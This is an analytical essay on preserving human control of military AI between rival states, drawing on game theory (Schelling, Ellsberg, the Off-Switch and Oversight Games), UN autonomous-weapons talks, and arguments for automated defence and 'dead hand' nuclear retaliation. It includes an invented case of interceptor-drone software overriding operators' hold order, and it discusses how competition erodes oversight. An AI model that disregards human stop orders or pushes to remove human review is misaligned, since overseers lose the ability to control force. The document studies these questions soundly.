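# Human control of AI when two rival states can each act first

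## What it means for AI to defer to humans when two states compete

Some military systems can detect a possible attack, choose a response and carry it out faster than a person can follow. Human control of such systems means that people still decide whether a state uses force, and the machines wait for that decision. Control is harder to keep when two rival states both have these systems, because each side's willingness to wait depends partly on what it expects the other side's machines to do. The main example is the United States and China, in nuclear, conventional and cyber operations.

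In a hypothetical case, an AI system defending an air base detects what looks like a salvo of missiles and recommends a strike on the launchers. The officers on duty have about four minutes to decide. They may lose the base if they wait and the missiles are real. But they know that the rival's defences react automatically, so if they approve the strike and the alarm is false, those defences will respond to a real attack without anyone on that side choosing to.

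People are in control that night only if the AI holds its fire until the officers answer and the officers can do something useful with the four minutes, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early campaign report against autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into these three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human input. The officers at the air base are in the loop. Their counterparts across the border are on the loop if someone there could stop the automatic reply in time, and out of it otherwise.

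The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are convenient and widely used, but imprecise. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping them, points out that a person's position depends on which process the loop describes. In his example, a driver who sets and cancels adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The same goes for a fighter pilot who "calls plays" for a group of uncrewed aircraft.

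US defence officials have also moved toward accepting less direct human control. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of North American air defence, told a Senate committee that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that they could work at "the speed of relevance". Four years later Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli reads Martell's remark as a sign that the Pentagon has changed its approach and that the human's place in the loop may not be permanent.

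### Deference and oversight

Deference is an AI system's disposition to wait for a human decision and accept it, including an order to stop. The review delay is the time the system spends waiting. Human oversight is a person's actual ability to understand, judge, change or stop what the system does, which depends on the circumstances they work in as well as on the person.

Writers use "control" in different ways. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word for technical and operational measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs, and use "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. By their definition, an officer who stops a launch exercises control. For the air base, the distinction that matters is instead between what the machine will do and what the officer can do.

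The US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, shows that a machine can defer to a human even when oversight fails. It detects and tracks the projectile, then fires hundreds of rounds only after a human operator certifies the target. But very little of the judgement behind the shot happens at that point. A former operator whom DiNapoli quotes said that the human "just presses the button", and that the job comes close to the limit of what people can react to in so short a time.

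The opposite failure has to be illustrated with an invented case. Operators order a battery of interceptor drones to hold, but the software ranks the incoming threat above the order and begins its launch sequence. A supervisor sees this and cuts power to the launchers with half a minute to spare. The software failed to defer, but human oversight still worked because the power switch works whatever the software does. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), addresses this sort of case. It would have states ensure that people can deactivate such weapons in time, or that the weapons can disable themselves.

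The supervisor needed her half minute to stop the launch, though, and with three seconds she could only have watched it. As the available time shrinks, people become unable to stop a machine that acts without waiting for them, and they give less thought to their decision when it does wait. A race for speed therefore damages oversight even if every system is perfectly deferential.

### How a person can be present and decide nothing

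Lack of time is only one reason human control can exist in name only. In 2014, the British campaign group Article 36 described an operator who presses a fire button each time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop by any ordinary definition. So is someone whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided, which Manheim and Homewood say puts a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process.

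Organisations sometimes put a human in the loop for reasons other than making decisions. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, on whom DiNapoli draws, counted nine roles that a human in the loop can play. Some are desirable, such as correcting errors or slowing the process down. Others include taking the blame afterwards and being a "warm body" whose job the rule preserves. If a rule requires a human in the loop but doesn't specify the role, any of the nine would satisfy it.

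A person may also have time and authority but not understand the machine. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Control of the steering had unintentionally shifted from one console to another, and in the minutes before the crash the crew tried to regain control of a ship that was being steered from a different station. The Navy's first report blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the new touch-screen system had made their errors more likely. The accident involved conventional ship controls and no hostile state, so it is only loosely comparable to the air-base case, but it shows that a machine's obedience is of little use to people who don't know which of their commands it is following.

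In a 2012 report, Human Rights Watch already counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. That definition is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much supervision is enough.

### Meaningful human control and the argument over it

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to define what deferring to humans means. The advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase into the United Nations debate with a briefing paper in 2014. Roughly, it means control in which the person has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. States have never agreed on a legal definition.

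DiNapoli compares four proposed definitions, which differ mainly on whether a person must be able to stop an attack once it is under way. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, requires full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross also require an ability to intervene. The definition from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, does not require this. It requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have trained on a properly designed and tested weapon.

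American experts adopted that last version in a glossary that the Brookings Institution (2024) published as part of an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese experts wrote their own glossaries, since the exercise was meant to help each team learn what the other means by its terms.

Whether the rival's automatic defences in the hypothetical are under meaningful human control depends on the definition. Suppose the rival's officers tested the defences, trained on them, took legal advice and switched them on last week knowing what they would do. This may well be meaningful human control under the American experts' definition, but it cannot be under the robot arms control committee's definition if nobody can call off the reply once missiles appear on the radar.

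DiNapoli, who takes the permissive side, thinks that a duty to be able to intervene is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 of them use defensive systems with some autonomy. His test is whether a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", and much of that shaping can take place in design and testing. Shaping outcomes in advance works well enough for a gun that shoots down mortar rounds, because the right response hardly varies. It is less reassuring for a strike on another state's launchers, where the right response depends on political circumstances at the time that engineers could not have tested for.

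Governments have also disagreed over the wording. The United States has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control" in international talks. It prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase used in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. DiNapoli thinks his own government has sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as if it meant manual operation. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic defends the word because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act.

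The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) settled for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its draft of December 2025 proposed to secure this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake by itself. People can set all of these limits beforehand, which raises the question of whether the phrase allows human judgement to come entirely before the machine selects its target. The group's chair asked delegations almost exactly that, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks. In September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript.

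The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's later remarks to a preparatory committee, recorded in another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It also complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An officer would need these properties, among others, to judge a machine's warning. In November a wider conference agreed to work on a possible accord for two more years but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A state that claims to keep its weapons under human control can therefore still mean almost any of the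 things described above.

### Nuclear command and three different decisions

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack and carry nuclear orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes NC3 from NC2, which in American doctrine is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. A president considering whether to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, may have only minutes to decide, though in other crises leaders could have days or weeks.

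"AI and the bomb" covers at least three decisions, though public debate tends to treat it as a single issue. A promise about one decision does not apply to the others.

**Using nuclear weapons.** Governments find it easiest to agree on who may authorise and execute a nuclear launch. The American and Chinese presidents said in 2024 that this decision should stay with humans. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, considers automated launch authority a well-understood danger that is relatively easy to prohibit. Writing in September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures. He added that the perception that a rival was reducing human oversight could be destabilising, even if it was false.

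**Using conventional or cyber force.** Machines such as C-RAM already use some force of this kind with little human involvement. The air-base hypothetical falls in this category. A pledge about nuclear launch would not cover it, even though a strike on a nuclear power's launchers could start a nuclear crisis.

When AI advises a leader, the software sorts the intelligence, flags the threat or proposes the target, and a person decides what to do. According to press reports, Israel's Gospel system recommends bombing targets in Gaza to human analysts. In a US Army demonstration in 2020, one program compiled sensor data, a second turned the data into target coordinates and a third matched the targets with weapons. DiNapoli notes that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to these three programs because none of them is itself a weapon.

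Leaders who don't know that AI shaped the advice they receive may have very little oversight, even if the AI is fully deferential. Advice still looks like the safest of these uses, because the human keeps all the formal authority. Shanahan counts automated launch among the gravest risks, but he regards AI's hidden influence on intelligence and decisions as a subtler and more systemic one. Errors can pass from one system to the next, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

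### Four views of where this leads

Some people expect competition to remove humans from decisions, because a state that waits for human approval will fear losing to a rival that doesn't. Others argue that states should delegate some decisions to machines, especially defensive ones that leave a person no time to think. A third group is less worried and expects states to keep humans in charge out of self-interest, since no government wants forces that could start a war on their own. A fourth group thinks rivals can preserve human control by agreement, provided each can tell whether the other is honouring it.

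## How expecting the other side to act first makes waiting costly

People who expect competition to push humans out of military decisions think this could happen even between careful governments that want peace and have AI systems that wait as long as they are told to, because neither government can be sure what the other will do. If officers think the rival may strike while they are still deliberating, they have a reason to deliberate less, and the rival's officers can work that out too.

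### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in the 1950s, when the fast systems were bombers and missiles. He illustrated it with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would be glad if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, so either man could fire even though neither wants to.

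Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether the fear of being attacked first can drive two rational players to attack even when both understand the danger. He examined a "multiplier" effect, in which a small chance of attack grows because each side fears what the other side fears. This effect depends on a first-move advantage, meaning that a side does better by acting before its rival than after it. Without that advantage, the two sides' guesses about each other would be harmless.

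Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned the idea into something people could calculate with. Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave the United States and the Soviet Union two options each, Wait and Strike. Three outcomes matter to a government in this scheme: no all-out war (N), striking first (F) and suffering the first strike (S). A government that strikes gets F. A government that waits gets N if the other side also waits, and S if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better only while the perceived chance of a strike by the other side stays below

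(N − F) / (N − S)

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". A government that much prefers peace to starting a war may still start one if it becomes sure enough that the other side is about to attack. He warned that when the critical risk is low, a strike could look rational even on very ambiguous signs of attack, which any warning system produces from time to time.

His example was a proposal to put slow-reacting missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would barely reduce what it gained by striking first, but they would greatly increase what it lost if the Americans struck first. Soviet critical risk would therefore fall. The Soviets would also have more reason to expect an American strike, since the missiles were mainly useful for striking first. Missiles meant to prevent an attack could thus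 make one more likely. The same is true of a fast AI-run strike force that is powerful if it strikes first but vulnerable if the enemy does.

Even if a rival intends to wait, a government can't be completely sure that it will. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) noted that leaders can take irrevocable action on a false alarm, and that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room. Part of that decision may also fall to people with delegated authority, who won't necessarily choose what the president would have chosen. Predelegation, which means granting advance authority to use force under stated conditions, raises this problem whether the authority goes to a colonel or to a computer.

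### Why an uncertain machine gains by asking

A state that fears attack might skip human review. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, is the usual starting point for working out what the state gives up by doing so. The paper models one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It has the same goal as the human but is unsure whether U is positive or negative. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

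If the robot acts, it can expect the average value of U, written E[U]. If it switches itself off, it gets zero. So the best it can do alone is whichever of these is larger. If it waits, and the human knows U and stops the action whenever U is negative, it keeps all the good outcomes and gets zero in place of the bad ones. Its expected result is then E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

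Because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or zero, its average can't be smaller than zero or the average of U. The amount by which it exceeds the larger of those two is V, the value of human judgement. V is zero when the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad, and positive whenever both remain possible. In this model the robot waits because the human may know something it doesn't, not out of obedience.

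Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend this single choice to a series. At every step an AI agent either acts or asks, and at the same moment a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks while the human is overseeing. Overman and Bayati gave the human no power to override an agent that doesn't ask, because they wanted to isolate what makes an agent willing to ask.

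The main theorem gives two conditions under which more autonomy is safe. A single function must capture what the human and the agent each gain by changing their own behaviour, and the human must not benefit merely from being asked more often. If both conditions hold, then whenever the agent does better at some step by acting instead of asking, the human does no worse. A designer can meet both conditions by giving the human and the agent the same reward. If their rewards differ slightly, the human may lose something, but only up to a limit that depends on the size of the difference.

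Overman and Bayati tested this in a small grid world where an agent had learned an efficient route before lava appeared across it. The agent learned to ask near the lava, and the simulated human learned to oversee there. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the players' rate of intervention fell from roughly half of all steps to 28.2%. A further experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. A language model played the human in this experiment, so the results are weak evidence about real supervisors.

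The Oversight Game adds a penalty for asking. In the lava experiment, the penalty was 0.1 for a question, another 0.1 for overseeing, and 50 for a violation. Leaving aside losses from detours, consulting the human was worthwhile whenever it reduced the chance of a violation by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the penalty for consulting had been 10 instead of 0.2, the reduction would have had to exceed 20 percentage points. Neither game includes a rival, but a rival could raise the penalty that much because it can act while the human is deciding.

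### Adding a rival

Suppose that waiting for the human carries a probability p that the rival strikes during the review delay, and that such a strike costs an extra loss L. The expected cost of waiting is p times L. A state then gains from deference only while

pL < V.

The numbers in this version of the air-base case are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. The alarm is real with probability 0.95. If it is real, striking the launchers is worth +10. If it is false, striking them is worth −100, because the rival's forces will retaliate.

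A system that strikes at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. A system that defers to a perfect judge gets 10 when the alarm is real and zero when it is false, or 9.5 on average. Deferring to the judge therefore adds 5. If L is 20, deferring is better only while p is below 5/20, or 0.25.

The value of p depends on what the rival does. Suppose the rival faces the same choice. If its systems also wait for a human, p is 0.1, since its officers could still approve a strike or make a mistake. If its systems act at once, p is 0.6. The home side can then expect the following:

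| | Rival waits | Rival acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Home side waits | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Home side acts at once | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A state does better to wait if its rival waits (7.5 against 4.5) and to act if its rival acts (4.5 against −2.5). The rival's table looks the same, so once both wait or both act, neither gains by changing its policy alone. Both states prefer that both wait, but nothing guarantees that they will.

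The home side should wait only if it is at least 70% sure that the rival will wait. At 70%, the overall chance of a strike during the review is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, which is the limit. Ellsberg's formula gives the same answer. With N at 7.5, F at 4.5 and S at −2.5, the critical risk is 3/10, so a side waits if it thinks the rival is less than 30% likely to act.

A simple example shows Schelling's multiplier. Suppose each side is 75% sure that the other will wait, which is enough for both to wait. One side then runs an exercise that looks aggressive, and its officers suspect that the rival is now only 65% sure of them. Their view of the rival's intentions hasn't changed, but a rival that is only 65% sure should act. They therefore become much less confident that it will wait, and now they should act too. This can happen even though neither side wanted it or miscalculated.

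### Changing the numbers

Small changes to the case move the required confidence a long way.

| Case | V | L | Waiting pays while p is below | What the home side should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | Wait if at least 70% sure that the rival waits |
| Smaller loss | 5 | 8 | 0.625 | Wait whatever the rival does |
| Human errs 20% of the time | 2.1 | 20 | 0.105 | Wait if at least 99% sure that the rival waits |
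| Human always approves | 0 | 20 | 0 | Act whatever the rival does |
| Alarm is real 99% of the time | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | Act whatever the rival does |

If the loss is cut from 20 to 8, the home side can wait without having to trust its rival. Even if the rival acts at once, the expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8, which is less than the judge is worth. For nuclear forces, the classic way to reduce the loss is a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, so their owner need not hurry. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces of this kind, which would not have to be launched at the first alarm.

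Human error reduces the benefit of waiting by much more than the error rate suggests. An officer who gets one case in five wrong rejects some real alarms and approves some false ones, which lowers the expected result of waiting from 9.5 to 6.6. Acting at once yields 4.5, so waiting for the officer adds only 2.1. A state would then have to be almost certain that its rival would not act first before waiting made sense. The 20% error rate is an assumption, and how often people err under time pressure would have to be measured.

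An officer who approves everything adds no judgement, and the C-RAM operator who just presses the button comes close to this. At the air base, a state that keeps such an officer in the loop accepts the danger of waiting without getting a real review. It would be better off with either a real review or none.

The last row of the table is perhaps the best argument that competition removes the human from the decision, because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong. If better sensors and software make the alarm right 99% of the time instead of 95%, acting at once yields 8.9 and deferring to a perfect human judge yields 9.9. The judge adds only 1, and waiting is no longer the better choice even against a rival that is certain to wait. Yet 1% of alarms are still false, and acting on one is as disastrous as before. A more accurate machine can therefore weaken the case for consulting a human,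 even though the human would still catch every mistake the machine makes.

### What the example leaves out

All of these results rest on simplifications, and they don't all push in the same direction.

Two of the example's simplifications make acting look better than it is. The example assumes that a side that acts at once faces no further danger of a strike, because it skips the review. Real first strikes miss some targets, and the rival's surviving forces may then be more dangerous than before. The example also gives the officers only two options. At a real base they could put aircraft in the air, move people to shelters or raise the alert level while they investigate, and these measures would protect them without starting a war.

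Some of the example's assumptions also favor waiting. Except in the row where the human errs, the human can always tell whether the alarm is real, although the officers may be looking at the same doubtful radar picture as the machine. The example also treats a strike during the review as equally likely whether the alarm is real or false. But a base that waits during a real attack is much more likely to be hit, and it may have nothing left to launch by the time the officers approve a response.

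The remaining assumptions are that both governments have the same payoffs and know them, that they choose once and can't talk, and that the machine shares its government's aims and follows its orders. The value of p also depends only on whether the rival waits, though in practice a thirty-second review and a four-minute one carry different risks. If the rival's weapons need an hour to arrive, cutting two minutes from the review gains almost nothing. The argument that speed removes the human applies only where the review takes up a large share of the time available.

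### Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas

The starting case is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to wait if it trusts the other to wait, and to act if it doesn't. Many people describe military competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to act whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both waited. The two games are easy to confuse because in either one, both sides can end up acting and regretting it.

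Two changes turn the example into a prisoner's dilemma. The first is a larger first-move advantage. If L is 60, a state that waits loses 6 even when its rival also waits. That is more than the judge is worth, so acting is always better for the state that does it. Both states would be content to act, however, so a dilemma also requires counting the damage a rival does by acting at once, which the simple version ignores. Suppose this damage is 10 and a state suffers it whether it acts or waits. If both states wait, each gets 3.5, and if both act, each gets −5.5. If only one acts, it gets 4.5 and the other gets −36.5. Both states therefore act, and each ends up worse off than if both had waited.

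With the original L of 20 and the same damage of 10, the game is still an assurance game. Both sides get 7.5 if they wait and −5.5 if they act, and a side that is sure its rival will wait still prefers to wait. The two cases would look much alike to an outside observer, who would see two hostile states, fast weapons and a bad outcome that everyone can foresee. They differ in whether a government would still act first if it were certain its rival would wait.

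Which remedies can work depends on whether the rivals are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, information is enough. Hotlines, inspections or visible human procedures can make each side confident enough that the other will wait, and then neither has any reason to act first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information achieves nothing by itself, because learning that the rival will wait only confirms that acting first is safe and advantageous. A remedy has to change the payoffs by making forces harder to destroy, adding to the drawbacks of acting early, or threatening a punishment that the rival believes in.

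Two recent studies disagree about which game describes the race to build advanced AI. This race unfolds over years rather than the minutes of a crisis, but the same strategic structure applies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. If such a system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, it reasons, racing would risk a great-power war, loss of control of the system and the end of democratic checks at home. States that understood this would prefer not to race as long as others didn't.

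Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might race anyway, using a calculation much like the one at the air base. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government that considers both outcomes equally terrible will race despite knowing the danger, because racing carries the smaller chance of disaster.

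Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the type of game by comparing what a country gains by rushing with the harm rushing does to everyone. Let A be the payoff for finishing first, B the payoff for finishing second, x the chance that a slower country still finishes first, and c the shared loss from a riskier system. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is what they call a coordination game, where mutual caution is as stable as mutual haste and better for both. Two governments with identical technology could therefore be in different games depending on how dangerous they believe it is.

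That result matters for crises too, because it means the game two countries are in can change with what their governments believe. A government that doubts its rival's early-warning software, or its own, has more reason to fear a mistaken strike and may be in an assurance game. A government may not be in one if it is convinced that a first strike would disarm its enemy.

Abraham and colleagues explain that players in a prisoner's dilemma who meet indefinitely and care about the future can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate later against anyone who cheats. This works less well if one round may end the game, and each side must be able to detect cheating. Peacetime decisions about how much to delegate to machines fit this repeated pattern reasonably well, since each state can watch the other's exercises and purchases for years. A disarming first strike doesn't fit it, because the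 victim may have no next round in which to retaliate.

Verification plays a different part in each game. Katzke and Futerman observe that it doesn't change the payoffs, so each side would still race if the other did, but it gives both sides grounds for confidence. Commitments are meant to change the payoffs, but they doubt that any realistic promise between states could do so when survival is at stake. Schelling made the political case for such cooperation in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, reprinted as Schelling (2005). He argued that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack is part of a sound military policy, not a renunciation of it.

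No one has measured p, L and V for the United States and China, so no one can say with confidence which game they are in. They may well be in different games at once. A cyber operation that disables an unsuspecting opponent may give a large advantage to whoever moves first, while a nuclear strike on an opponent with submarines at sea gives much less. A remedy that works in one game could therefore fail in the other.

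### Approval becomes veto, and veto becomes monitoring

In the worked example, the officers choose on the night whether to act or wait. Real armed forces make much of that choice years earlier, when they buy software and write procedures. Some writers think human control will disappear during those years without a crisis, and without anyone proposing to remove the human. At first an officer must approve each strike. Then the rival fields something faster, and the officer instead gets thirty seconds to object before the system fires. Later the alerts come too quickly for anyone to object, so the officer watches the screen and writes the report afterwards.

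Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, changing the human's role from approval to veto was enough to make a weapon autonomous, even though the same person sat at the same console. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) notes that this version covered weapons with a human on the loop, who could veto their actions, as well as those with the human out of it.

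In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer explain that a remotely controlled aircraft is at a disadvantage against an autonomous one because it has to send data to its operator and wait for a command. Once one side removes this delay, the other side's remotely controlled aircraft become the slower ones. Altmann and Sauer expect speed to matter most in every domain of unmanned warfare, and they think the resulting arms race would make crises more dangerous. The delay is real, and it already limits the human's role in some defensive weapons. But they assume that the same pressure will govern offensive weapons, where targets are harder to identify and mistakes do more harm.

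Altmann and Sauer support this with remarks that Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made in March 2016. Work said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete. Altmann and Sauer take him to mean that full delegation will inevitably follow. The remarks they quote are more cautious, since Work also said that the Pentagon hadn't fully figured the matter out. He described a pressure to delegate, and it is again an assumption that governments will give in to it.

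The steps could happen quickly and be hard for a rival to see, because converting a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one is largely a matter of software. Altmann and Sauer mention Taranis, an experimental British combat drone. Britain's Ministry of Defence described it as "fully autonomous" and able to defend itself with almost no operator input, but also said that weapons would always remain under human control. A foreign planner who read both statements would have little idea what value of p to assume, and a cautious one would assume a high value. Human control on one side can therefore begin to erode because of a mistaken belief about the other.

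In *When Speed Kills* (2019), political scientist Michael Horowitz separated two parts of the problem. Autonomous weapons may operate faster, and they may leave people with less control over what happens in battle. In the worked example, a faster rival raises p, and weaker human control at home lowers V. Either change makes waiting less attractive, and a state that automates in response to a faster rival tends to weaken its own human control.

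Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, called the possible result a "flash war". He took the name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply before most recovered within the hour. Exchanges responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but two hostile armed forces have no authority above them that could halt the fighting. Frank Sauer made the same comparison in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* and argued that nobody could test or foresee how two adversaries' autonomous systems would interact at speed. A 2020 RAND commentary also predicted that autonomous weapons would make future confrontations between the United States and Russia less stable.

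The flash crash shows that automated systems built by competitors can interact in ways none of their owners intended. The same may not be true of weapons, because trading programs send thousands of orders a second to a shared market, while most weapons take time to reach their targets. Cyber operations may be the closest military parallel. Flash war is for now a plausible inference from how markets behaved. An article on escalation in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, acknowledges that the lack of real-world examples has limited understanding of these risks.

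Recent work on AI safety has extended the erosion argument beyond weapons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power, because institutions that no longer depend on human participation have less reason to serve human interests. Competition speeds this up, since an institution that keeps people in roles where they slow it down may lose to one that doesn't. Grey and Segerie, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), also treat the gradual loss of human agency as a risk that can arise without AI misbehaving, and they count race dynamics among the factors that make every other risk worse.

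Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list gradual disempowerment, alongside escalation, among the military risks that arms control should address. They also describe the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its services. AI is meant to sort and interpret incoming information with growing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide sooner. One part of the plan links this network to nuclear command, control and communications. The claim that commanders will gradually lose their own judgement under such a plan is a forecast.

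If they do lose it, the loss could reinforce itself. Officers who mostly monitor get less practice at judging alarms and see less of the evidence behind them, so they probably make more mistakes, which lowers V and strengthens the case for consulting them less. In the worked example with L at 20, it is still just worth waiting for an officer who errs 20% of the time if the rival is almost certain to wait. At an error rate of about 21%, waiting is no longer worthwhile even if the rival is certain to wait, and a treaty or hotline that only reassured the two sides could not change that.

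## The case for letting machines act without waiting

When a person's review adds little and the delay is dangerous, a state may do better to let the machine act. People have made this case for machines ranging from a gun that protects one ship to a system that would launch a country's nuclear missiles. Some argue that certain attacks leave nobody time to decide. Others think an automatic response deters attack, because a rival can't hope to profit from the state's hesitation. Veterans of the Soviet missile forces say that partly automating retaliation let their leaders wait, because retaliation no longer depended on those leaders staying alive.

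### Attacks that leave only seconds

A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect an anti-ship missile flying at five metres until the missile is roughly 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and one travelling at three times the speed of sound takes less than 30 seconds. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defence, has a range of only a kilometre or two, so it has a few seconds to hit a missile. Sailors can switch it to a mode in which it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself.

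Holding back an automatic defensive gun can be fatal. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby, and it never fired.

Defences against rockets and short-range missiles on land work under similar time limits. Cyber attacks can also move faster than people can respond. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Security software therefore often blocks traffic or disconnects an infected machine before an analyst has looked at the alert.

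These defences also tend to do little harm when they act by mistake. In the air-base example, striking on a false alarm was worth −100 because the rival would retaliate. Suppose instead that the machine fires an interceptor, which falls into the sea if there is no missile, and that this error is worth −1. Acting at once is then worth 9.45 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.5, a difference of only 0.05. With L still at 20, waiting is better only if the chance of being hit during the review is below 0.25%.

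Automatic defences can do harm by mistake, as when American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. An enemy can also trigger them deliberately, with cheap decoys that drain their ammunition or forged traffic that makes a network cut off its own users. Defenders of automation can reply that people set the limits in advance, such as a target's permitted speed, height and direction, and can switch the system off when friendly aircraft are near. They can add that a human gunner might fall for the decoys too. This reply is good for the open sea but weaker for crowded airspace. Shooting down a missile does at least leave leaders as free to negotiate as before, and perhaps freer, because they have fewer losses to avenge.

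### Automatic retaliation as a deterrent

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) extended the argument about speed from defence, where the time available is seconds, to nuclear retaliation, where it is minutes. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes to respond. American nuclear command and control was built when attacks took longer, so a president might not be able to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order in time.

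They worry about what a rival would conclude from this, because they think deterrence works only if the rival believes that a surprise attack can't prevent retaliation. To preserve that belief, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the pre-approved response that best fitted it and direct American forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title suggests. They set out three alternatives: forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways; a policy of striking first on intelligence warning; and missiles near a rival's borders, which would shorten its decision time and perhaps push it into arms control. They also conceded that AI fails often, and that there is no series of practice games from which a machine could learn nuclear war. They mainly wanted some answer to shrinking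 decision time. War on the Rocks, which had published the proposal, published their follow-up, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in March 2024.

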